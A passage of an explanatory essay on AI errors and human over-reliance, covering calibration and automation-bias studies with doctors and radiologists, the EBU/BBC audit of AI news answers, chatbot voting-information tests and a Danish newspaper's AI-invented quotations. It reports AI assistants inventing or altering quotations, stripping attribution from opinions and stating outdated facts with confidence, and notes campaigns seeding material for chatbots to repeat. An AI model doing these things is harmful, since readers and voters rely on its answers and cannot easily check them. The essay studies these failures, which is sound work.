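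Most errors don't change a decision. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) explains that a wrong probability does harm only when it leads to a different action than the true probability would. If the threshold for acting is 2%, an error that lowers an estimate from 60% to 40% doesn't change the decision, because both estimates are above the threshold.

But errors that do reverse a decision can look harmless too. Across 100 floods like the one above, each with a 3% chance that someone at the campsite needs rescue, sending a boat every time would mean about 97 needless trips, a loss of 97 units if each trip counts as one. Keeping the boat back every time would miss about three emergencies, a loss of 150 units. The false detail leads to the worse policy, yet in about 97 of the 100 floods it appears to have saved a trip. An agency that judged each error by its outcome would usually conclude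 that it did no harm.

People also make mistakes. Kim and colleagues report that human reference translations contained errors in 19% to 87% of passages, depending on the languages, and that the best machine system outscored the human reference in all three language pairs tested in 2024.

The medical evidence is mixed. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026) had doctors rate 292 pairs of summaries without knowing which were AI-generated. The total scores did not differ, but both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the doctors' summaries and only 85.3% of the AI ones. The reviewers noted no hallucinations, but they didn't have the full patient records, so they could have missed plausible inventions. Even if there were none, a sample of 292 rules out only hallucination rates above about 1%.

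A fair comparison has to weigh errors by the harm they can do. Wong and Wong (2026), in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, gave triage errors weights of 5, 2 or 1 according to their danger. Nurses had a harm score of 19.5 per 100 patients, compared with 20.3 for a plain language model and 13.7 for one that could consult guidelines and past cases. The ranking depends on the weights. Based on the published counts, raising the middle weight from 2 to 3 would give the plain model a lower harm score than the nurses.

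To settle the question, researchers would need to compare decisions based on AI-drafted reports that have had the usual review with decisions based on human-written reports on the same evidence. The decision-makers should not know which kind of report they have. Assessors with access to all the evidence would then count the wrong decisions and weight each by the harm it caused, including harm from delay, since an accurate report may arrive too late to be useful.

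*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist, cites a review of 30 studies of medical summaries, only one of which analysed the risks to patients. A study would also have to be large to detect rare but serious harm. If one report in 1,000 caused a serious wrong decision (an illustrative rate), a study of 300 reports would have about a 74% chance of including none.

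## Why people believe fluent answers

The flood report calculations assumed that a reviewer catches 80% of errors, which may be far too high. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports that people who consulted a chatbot in one experiment accepted about 80% of its wrong answers. If a reviewer caught only 20% of errors, about 27% of the 40-claim reports would go out with at least one mistake, rather than 8%.

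Readers who cannot check a claim have to judge it by other cues, such as how easy the text is to read, how long it is, how confidently it is worded, whether it comes with an explanation or citations, and whether the same tool was right last time. These cues are often useful when the writer is a person, because people who are unsure tend to hesitate or qualify what they write. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Shaw points out that AI shows few such signs of doubt and rarely describes a subject as outside its area. A model can write the name of a nonexistent clinic as smoothly as that of a real one.

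### Length and confident wording

The probability a model assigns to the answer it chose is a kind of confidence. Users normally see only the text, not this number. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured two differences between the model's confidence and the user's.

The calibration gap is the difference between how closely the model's confidence matches its actual accuracy and how closely the user's confidence does. To measure each match, the researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

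ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |conf_m − acc_m|

Here n_m is the number of answers in group m, N is the total number of answers, conf_m is the average confidence in the group and acc_m is the share of its answers that were right. Suppose a user has 95% confidence in 20 answers, 12 of which are right, and 55% confidence in another 20, 11 of which are right. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 35 percentage points in the first group and matches it in the second, so the ECE is 17.5 percentage points.

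The discrimination gap is the difference in how well the two kinds of confidence separate right answers from wrong ones. AUC measures this separation as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. Good calibration doesn't guarantee good discrimination. A user who puts 60% on every answer from a model that is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which answers to distrust.

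In the first experiment, 122 people judged answers to exam questions or trivia from the models' ordinary explanations. Their AUC was only about 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' own confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78. The models therefore had usable information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations didn't convey it. On the exam questions, people also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. The researchers had chosen questions from across the range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time, which left a lot of room for overconfidence.

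A second experiment with 179 people varied the wording and length of the explanations. The researchers instructed the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of their real confidence. Each increase in stated certainty raised people's confidence in the answer. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version, of about nine words, gave only the answer and the expression of certainty. People trusted the short explanations more than these bare answers, and the long ones most. But the extra text didn't help them spot wrong answers (AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare answers).

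This result nearly isolates the effect of length, but a longer explanation also contains more reasons, and people may have responded to those rather than to the number of words.

Steyvers and his colleagues then simulated a system whose wording matches its confidence by keeping only the responses in which the two already matched. Both gaps narrowed, but the participants' own answers to the exam questions did not become more accurate. Most of them lacked the knowledge to do better. When they departed from the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is more useful to someone who can act on it, such as an editor who can hold a story or a nurse who can ask the patient again.

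These experiments used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all of which are now old. Newer models are right more often, so the size of the gaps is probably out of date. The way people respond to long or confident text seems less likely to have changed.

### Explanations and citations

An explanation should help a reader find mistakes, since a bad argument is a reason to doubt its conclusion. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether explanations do help, using problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school but generally couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each judged eight AI answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. There were five groups of 25 people, and each group saw different material with the answers.

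| Material shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The paper concludes that one-sided arguments and written reasoning create false trust, but its figures only weakly support this. It defines false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. By that measure, the group with no explanation had the highest rate, 47.3%, compared with 41% to 44% for the other groups. The one-sided argument made people accept more wrong answers, but it increased their acceptance of right answers by much more.

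Giving arguments on both sides looks like the best option because it was the only one that clearly improved the results in both columns. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of seven points could easily be due to chance.

Participants accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the model's written reasoning helpful and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful, but their judgments were correct less often when they found it helpful (55.8% versus 66.7%). Feeling that one understands the reasoning seems to be a poor sign that the answer is right.

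Citations may work differently because they give the reader somewhere else to look. Palod and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim and co-authors that used general knowledge questions. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while either sources or inconsistencies in the answer made them rely less on wrong ones.

Some links may not have this benefit. A source presumably protects a reader best when it is relevant and the reader opens it, but fewer than half of the people who use chatbots for news say they often open the sources. An unopened link could still make an answer look well researched. To test this, researchers would need to compare the same wrong answer with no citation, with a citation that contradicts it and with an irrelevant one, and record who opens the links.

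### Following a chatbot's wrong answers

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They distinguish it from using a calculator, where the person still directs the reasoning. Their three experiments had 1,372 participants in total and used an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of questions that each have an answer that seems obvious but is wrong. In the best-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

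In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions and the obvious wrong answer to others, each with a short rationale. People working alone answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. People with the chatbot answered 71.0% correctly when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong.

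Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. Access to the chatbot also raised their average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of anyway, and participants working alone got more than half of the questions wrong. Some participants who "followed" the bad advice would therefore have made the same mistake without it. The drop in accuracy is a better measure of the harm, although it understates the effect of consulting the chatbot because it includes questions on which participants didn't consult it.

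The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per question. Participants working alone got 32.6% of questions right with the time limit and 46.9% without it. But those who consulted the chatbot followed wrong advice about as often with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%). The similar rates are mildly reassuring for newsrooms and emergency centres, where people work under time pressure.

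In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% in the control group, though they still accepted more than half of it. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they had become better at telling correct advice from wrong advice, not just more suspicious.

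The experiment combined money with feedback, so it's unclear which helped. This matters because an organisation can reward accuracy but can't always give prompt feedback. An editor may not learn for days that a name was wrong, and an emergency manager may never learn that someone was waiting at the campsite.

In the first experiment, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice, while people who scored higher on a short reasoning test were less likely to do so.

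### Losing the habit of saying "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave counted right and wrong answers, but a careful reader can also decline to answer. An editor can leave out a detail, and a nurse can write "unknown". *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 people, on how AI affects this choice. The researchers asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The model, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong.

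In the experiment with the largest effect, people declined to answer 44% of the time without AI and 3% of the time when they could consult it. In the other four experiments, when no money was at stake, people declined between 17% and 36% of the time without AI and between 1% and 6% with it. The 17% rate came from the experiment that also asked people how confident they were, which may have encouraged them to guess.

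Across the conditions without money at stake, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. The AI group attempted more questions and got fewer right, so some people must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out. Confidence rose from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale in the one experiment that measured it.

The researchers then paid some participants 10 cents for a right answer, took away 10 cents for a wrong one and paid nothing for "I don't know". With reminders of these rules before every question, people without AI declined to answer 41% of the time and got 27% of all questions right. Those with AI declined 8% of the time and got 16% right. At these rates, people without AI would lose about half a cent per question, and people with AI about six cents. The money helped somewhat. Participants consulted the AI less often and got more answers right than when nothing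 was at stake.

In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, much as AI summaries do in search results. When no money was at stake, the rate at which participants declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%. An AI answer can therefore affect people who didn't seek it out.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation, because the AI was nearly always wrong, but that seems too strong. The participants didn't know how bad the advice was, and they didn't find out after each question whether they had been right. If a chatbot had usually served them well before, it was reasonable to trust it on a film question, especially when a wrong answer had no penalty. The researchers chose an unusually weak model for these questions, and the leading models they checked often got all but the hardest one right.

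The experiments show that people will replace "I don't know" with a wrong answer when one is available. They don't establish whether people do this to the same degree with a model that is usually right.

### Doctors and radiologists

Professionals can also be misled, even though they know more about their subject than the participants in most of these studies. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

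Doctors who received error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received errors in three of six recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If both groups did equally well where the advice was sound, the difference on the three faulty recommendations would have been about twice as large. Doctors could choose whether to consult the AI, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

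The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so it can't show whether training helps. It also had no group without AI, so it can't show how the doctors given faulty advice would have done on their own.

The best-known experiment with radiologists tested their reliance on a system with a good record. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms using the standard categories for how suspicious a finding is. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct so that the product would seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

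Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Both drops are measured against correct advice rather than unaided reading, so part of each may be the loss of useful help. Every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of their trust came from the product's record. A second group that was shown a wrong suggestion early on would have helped to measure this.

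Two other studies found that experience gives better protection. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 trainee radiologists written breast-imaging cases with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. When the estimate was wrong, early-stage trainees chose the right next step 45.3% of the time, down from 77.3%. Advanced trainees' results hardly changed, at 89.3% and 90.7%. Early-stage trainees rated their confidence in the wrong estimates 3 out of 5, so they apparently had some doubts, but they still made worse decisions.

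*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a similar pattern in nine readers of brain scans. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. For very experienced readers, it stayed at 63.3%. With so few readers, neither study can rule out a modest effect on experts.

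People can also trust a system when it flags nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers. Their median detection rate for cancers that the AI failed to flag was 71% without the AI's help and 39% with it. The equivalent for someone reading an AI summary would be to assume that it leaves out nothing important.

Counting how often doctors agree with bad advice exaggerates its influence, as it did with Shaw and Nave's chatbot. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, avoided this by generating AI suggestions even when doctors couldn't see them. When the suggestion was wrong, doctors who couldn't see it still gave a matching diagnosis 38.8% of the time, compared with 55.8% for doctors who could. The 17-point difference is a fairer estimate of the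 bad advice's influence, though it was not statistically significant.

In the same study, doctors using the AI included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% without it. So the AI may have misled the doctors in some cases while still making them more accurate overall. Only 13 doctors took part, they could not use any other reference material, and one author is affiliated with the company that makes the system.

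### Whether fluency is the cause

These experiments show that people often accept wrong AI answers, but they don't show that fluency is the reason. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent, confident language worsens automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice and discount evidence against it. But none of the studies in the review tested this directly.

Some evidence suggests that an answer doesn't have to be fluent for people to believe it. Dratsch's radiologists saw a suggested category, and the readers of brain scans saw marks on an image. Some people in both groups followed the mistakes, though neither group saw much prose. In the film experiments, only the first study used a live model, which was instructed to answer briefly, and later studies reused its answers. Sánchez also describes an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, but some were told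 it came from an AI and others that it came from a human expert. The advice reduced accuracy by a similar amount in both cases, so part of the problem may be how people take advice from any source.

Fluency isn't enough to make people believe an answer. Goh and colleagues had 50 doctors work through difficult written cases with or without GPT-4. Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. If doctors simply accepted fluent answers, those with GPT-4 should have scored much closer to 92%. The trial didn't establish why they failed to benefit, but they may have ignored good advice.

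Sánchez suggests that how much AI advice helps depends on how easily someone can check it. A radiologist can look again at the part of an image that the AI has flagged, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes almost as much reasoning as making one. This would explain why AI helps with some tasks more than others, but it is untested. If it's right, tools that help people verify an answer could do more good than changing how the answer sounds.

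To isolate fluency, an experiment would have to present the same claims with the same length, stated confidence and reasons, and vary only how easy the text is to read. Steyvers and colleagues come closest by varying the wording, but this also changed the stated confidence. Marcoccia and colleagues list three explanations that their data can't separate: people may trust AI, having an answer available may make committing to it seem to have less of a downside, or fluent text may suppress the feeling of doubt. Until someone runs the experiment, the evidence supports blaming confident wording and length more than fluency itself.

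### When relying on AI is reasonable

Accepting an answer without checking it can be sensible if the source is usually right. Shaw and Nave make this point, and their results support it. Their chatbot was wrong about half the time, but participants who had access to it got about 51% of the questions right on average, compared with 46% for those working alone. If people behaved the same way at other error rates, access to the chatbot would lower average accuracy only when it was wrong more than about 64% of the time.

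The AI has to be more accurate to be worth consulting when the errors it introduces do more harm than the errors it prevents. If each introduced error did 50 times as much harm as each prevented one, the same illustrative ratio as for a missed emergency in the flood, the AI would have to be right about 97% of the time. That is a demanding standard for a model working on a long case report, though perhaps not for one describing a simple photograph.

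Most of these experiments also gave people far more wrong answers than a good system would. About half the answers were wrong in the studies by Shaw and Nave and by Palod and colleagues. In Dratsch's study, 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong, and almost all the film answers were wrong too. The experiments therefore can't predict how many bad decisions AI will cause in everyday use.

They may even underestimate how often people will accept any one error. A subeditor who has read 200 accurate summaries has much less reason to suspect the next one than someone who sees a mistake every few minutes, and may check it less carefully. More accurate models would then produce fewer errors, but readers would be likely to miss a larger share of them. Measuring this would take a long study with rare errors, ideally one in which participants do their normal work and don't know which text contains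 the mistake.

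## Errors in AI news answers and newsroom drafts

An AI error can reach a news reader in two ways. An assistant such as ChatGPT may answer the reader's question directly, so that only the reader can catch a mistake. Or a journalist may use a model on documents or notes, and then the journalist, and usually an editor, has a chance to catch the mistake before publication.

More people are using chatbots for news. Advanced Television's *Trust in news hits record low* (2026) reports that 10% of people in the Reuters Institute's latest global survey do so, up three percentage points in a year, as do 16% of under-35s. Other people see AI news text without asking for it. Simon's *AI is becoming an information gateway* (2026) describes a nine-country survey in which an average of 20% had seen a bullet-point AI news summary. Reeves's *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*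 (2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

### The EBU and BBC study

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran one of the largest tests of AI news answers. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries questioned the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages in May and June of that year. All of them asked the same 30 core questions, taken from real audiences, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" Some added questions about local news, for a total of 3,113. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible.

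Journalists then rated 2,709 answers to the core questions on five criteria:

- accuracy, including the accuracy of direct quotations
- sourcing, or whether the cited pages support the claims
- separation of opinion from fact
- editorialisation, which means adding a point of view that the cited source did not express
- context, or whether a non-expert would get a complete picture that does not mislead

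For each criterion, the journalists could record no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know". They did not know which assistant had written an answer, according to DW's *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025).

The study found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers, and an issue of some kind in 81%. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers, followed by accuracy (20%), context (14%) and separating opinion from fact (6%).

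| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

The assistants were almost equally accurate, with significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of answers, so Gemini's poor result comes mainly from sourcing. About 42% of its answers had no link to a specific page. Over half made a claim about sources that was wrong or impossible to check, such as "according to RTVE and other sources" with no link to RTVE, the Spanish broadcaster.

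The EBU suspects that asking for a particular broadcaster's material caused some of this, because Gemini would name the broadcaster without finding anything it had published. Few people phrase their questions that way, so the problem may be less common in ordinary use. If Gemini were excluded, about 34% of answers would have a significant issue.

### Why 45% is not a hallucination rate

The EBU press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) says this happens "45% of the time", which is a stronger claim than the ratings support. An answer could be true in every detail and still count towards the 45% because it had no links or left out important background.

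The 20% with significant accuracy problems is closer to a hallucination rate, but it may be too low because journalists could have recorded unsupported claims under sourcing or rated small mistakes as "some issues".

Many of the accuracy problems were out-of-date facts. In late May 2025, Copilot named Francis as the current pope and then gave the date of his death. It also wrote that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford", based on a BBC article from 2006. The vaccine answer is faithful to its source but false, like the summary that repeated a resident's post about the wrong bridge.

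Other errors changed a single detail. Gemini wrote that a new law would make it illegal to buy disposable vapes, but the law banned selling and supplying them. ChatGPT wrote that Merseyside Police had reopened a murder investigation after a man's exoneration. According to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation began while his appeal was under way. The BBC's reviewer considered the error unfair to the police and thought it would have led to a complaint if a journalist had published it.

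Quotations were a particular weakness. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had significant problems with its accuracy. When the BBC asked why Birmingham's refuse collectors were on strike, Perplexity gave two quotations that seem to be invented and altered another. The union's leader had said that members could not afford "savage pay cuts", which Perplexity changed to "drastic pay reductions". The meaning is similar, but readers expect quotation marks to contain the speaker's exact words.

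The assistants also declined to answer only 17 of the 3,113 questions. When asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini denied that this had happened, although two astronauts had just spent nine months there instead of eight days. It suggested that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film.

The average depends heavily on which 30 questions were asked. For example, 47% of answers about deaths in the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

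The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, because they compete with assistants for audiences and CBC/Radio-Canada is suing OpenAI over copyright. Blind review reduces the risk of bias but doesn't remove it, since the reviewers knew they were judging AI. Nobody rated the broadcasters' own articles the same way, so the study can't show how much less reliable the assistants are than ordinary news.

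The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024. Among answers to the BBC's own questions, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% in that test to 37% in the later one. The share with accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The earlier test used paid versions of three of the assistants and the later one used free versions, so the comparison may understate the improvement.

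The EBU said in 2025 that it hoped to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it does not appear to have repeated it in 2026. In July, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still relied on the 2025 figures. Those figures cover models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now well out of date.

Forum AI put more than 3,100 news questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and that 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. The 90% figure combines all three kinds of failure, so it is not a rate of factual errors.

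### Voting information in 2026

Answers to questions about how to vote are easier to check than answers about a trade war, because election offices publish the correct information. Voting questions also involve many rare facts. States United's *AI and Elections* explains that registration deadlines, postal voting procedures and polling places in the United States can differ by state, county or precinct.

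Before the November 2026 midterm elections, the consultancy Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots with real voters' questions for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. McQue (2026) reported the results in an NPR story, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of October's answers on voting logistics were inaccurate or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for example into going to vote on the wrong day.

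Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. About a third of Claude's answers were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If every chatbot received the same number of questions, the other four must have averaged about 7%.

In one answer, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Voters who rely on such an answer may register too late and lose the chance to vote, whereas a deadline that was too early would probably just lead them to register early.

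Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers ran part of the test through the API, the interface for software developers. The nonprofit said it had compared Claude's answers from the API and the website and found them similar. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers to election questions.

The results could also depend on whether a chatbot searches the web. Anthropic explains that Claude learns from a fixed set of data and needs web search to find recent information. A chatbot that doesn't search could therefore give the rules from an earlier election. It's not clear how many of the errors arose this way.

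Two other tests in 2026 suggest that missing information is now at least as big a problem as false information. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by the disinformation research group ISD, classed 29% of answers to general questions in English as incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. Only 12% could have seriously misled a voter. Most of the rest were accurate but left out something useful, such as a deadline or another way to prove one's identity. Some errors were still basic, such as when a model called Muse Spark twice gave the election date as 4 November, a day late.

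States United found no factual errors when it retested two AI tools in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan in 2026, CyberScoop reports. But ChatGPT gave an incomplete list 88.9% of the time when asked who was running in primaries for governor. A definition of hallucination that covers only what a model writes would exclude these omissions, even though a voter might never learn that a candidate exists.

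### Journalists working from documents

Journalists can check a model's output against the documents they gave it. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) tested how much journalists would have to correct. The study used a collection of 300 documents about attempts to ban TikTok in the United States, almost all news articles and legal papers.

They wrote five requests, from a broad one for the main arguments for a ban to a narrow one for details from particular court cases. They tested ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google product that retrieves passages from the user's documents and cites them. They gave each tool 10, 100 or all 300 documents, except that ChatGPT could not take more than 100. One of the researchers then checked the 40 outputs sentence by sentence.

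Twelve of the 40 outputs (30%) contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% (2 of 15) for NotebookLM. Hagar and his co-authors recommend that newsrooms choose tools that cite their sources, but their sample is too small to support this firmly. If all three tools were equally reliable, a gap this large between NotebookLM and the other two would occur about 15% of the time. The tools also use different models, so the citations may not explain the difference.

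The errors tended to occur together in the same outputs. A faulty output from Gemini contained four hallucinations on average, one from NotebookLM three and one from ChatGPT 1.5. The flood example has the same pattern, in which fewer reports are faulty but each faulty one is worse.

Their most useful finding is that the tools often removed the attribution from an opinion and presented it as fact. For example, a senator's view, expressed at a hearing, became a plain statement about the dangers of TikTok. Sometimes a tool wrote that something "is seen as" a threat without saying who saw it that way. The tools also made unfounded claims about the documents, such as that an article was for a general audience.

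AI assistants that answer the public's questions also present opinion as fact. When Czech Radio asked what NATO does, Copilot stated as fact that membership offers the best security guarantees in modern history. The EBU traced the claim to an interview with a politician.

Errors like these are hard to spot because the claim is in the document. An editor who searches the file for "security guarantees" will find the words and may be satisfied, but has to check who said them to catch the error. This check matters even more with court papers, where a missing attribution can make one side's allegation read as established fact.

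Hagar and his co-authors conclude that journalists should concentrate on interpretation and attribution, which is good advice. They also conclude that names and figures are likely to be accurate, which is risky to assume. Several of the hallucinations they found contained made-up quotations. Even if none of the 40 outputs had included an invented person, the true rate could still be as high as about 7%.

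### False quotations in print

In May 2026 the Danish daily Berlingske published an article about a drinking water report by the country's economic advisers. According to B.T.'s *Berlingske-ansat vender tilbage til arbejde efter opdigtede citater* (2026), the article included made-up quotations, passages and people, which Berlingske attributed to "incorrect use of an AI tool".

In one error, the article misquoted the report's claim that purifying water would have to become very cheap before it made more economic sense than a ban. In the original, the advisers noted that this was so "despite uncertainty about both estimates". The article left out both the advisers and the uncertainty.

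The article also quoted three professors. A journalist at Information, another Danish newspaper, tried to find them and could not trace two. The third name matched a real researcher, who worked at a different university from the one in the article and had never spoken to Berlingske. A quick search for that name might have seemed to confirm that the expert was real. Trying to contact all three professors would have exposed the problem before publication.

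Berlingske published the false quotations despite already having rules on AI use. Its editor-in-chief said the paper doesn't allow AI to write its articles and requires a journalist to work through any material from an AI tool. Nobody followed either rule in this case. Both rules depend on the person using the tool, and nobody else at the paper stopped the quotations before publication.

After the inquiry from Information, Berlingske corrected the article and suspended the employee. An outside consultant then examined the employee's other articles since the start of the year and found no more errors of this kind. Four of them had small mistakes unrelated to AI. Berlingske announced in June that the employee could return to work.

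According to Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, The New York Times published an AI summary of the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre's views as a direct quotation. The summary might have been acceptable as a paraphrase, but the quotation marks made it false because he had not used those words. Checking the quotation against a recording or transcript would have revealed the error, even if the editor did not know that AI had been involved.

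Tobitt's list also includes articles by fake authors. The Mississippi Free Press published one such column, written by AI, and became suspicious only when the name on the invoice didn't match the byline. This was deliberate deception rather than hallucination, but it shows that newsrooms sometimes discover AI problems by luck.

We can't estimate from these cases how often AI errors get into print, because they include only errors that somebody noticed. Berlingske's review is more informative because the consultant also checked articles that nobody had complained about, but it covered only one employee. Readers can't easily judge for themselves either. According to Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Transparency in European News Media* (2026), an EU transparency rule has applied since August 2026 to AI-generated text published to inform the public, but it doesn't ban newsrooms from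 using AI.

### How a published error spreads

Once an error is published, other outlets can copy it and AI assistants can retrieve it. The EBU gives a probable example, in which Radio-Canada asked ChatGPT whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as calling the measures a "stupid trade war". Trudeau had actually said, "It's a very stupid thing to do." Several outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war, and Radio-Canada's reviewer thought ChatGPT had probably picked up the phrase from them. If so, ChatGPT presented the journalists' paraphrase as a quotation.

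An error can look well supported when outlets copy it from one another. Suppose an outlet doing its own reporting has a 10% chance of publishing a certain false quotation. Three outlets working independently would all publish it only 0.1% of the time, so their agreement would be strong evidence that the quotation is real. If two of them copied the first, all three would publish it 10% of the time. An assistant that retrieves the three pages may have no way to tell whether the outlets copied, and a reader who sees three links will probably find the answer more convincing.

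It can also be hard to trace a claim to its source. In an answer about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini cited a Wikipedia page without linking to it. That page attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and referred to a paywalled article in Le Monde. Wikipedia pages made up 58% of the 108 sources Radio-Canada counted in ChatGPT's answers to its questions, and many of those pages will themselves rely on news reports.

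After an outlet corrects the original article, every other outlet that repeated the error has to notice the correction and make its own. An old page can remain available for years, as the 2006 article on bird flu did. A model may also have learned the error in training and can then repeat it without retrieving any page.

According to Bot Mutiny, NPR found that political campaigns and influence operations write material in the hope that chatbots will repeat it.

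News organisations can lose trust because of errors made by AI assistants. In BBC research that the EBU cites, 42% of UK adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors. The news outlet can't correct an assistant's answer and may never see it.

Errors can also come back to newsrooms when journalists use AI assistants for research. A reporter who finds a quotation in an AI answer that cites several articles may reasonably assume that someone has checked it. But repeated wording doesn't confirm the quotation unless at least one of the articles' writers heard the speaker or read the original text, so the reporter would do better to look for the original recording or text.

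## Errors in AI medical triage

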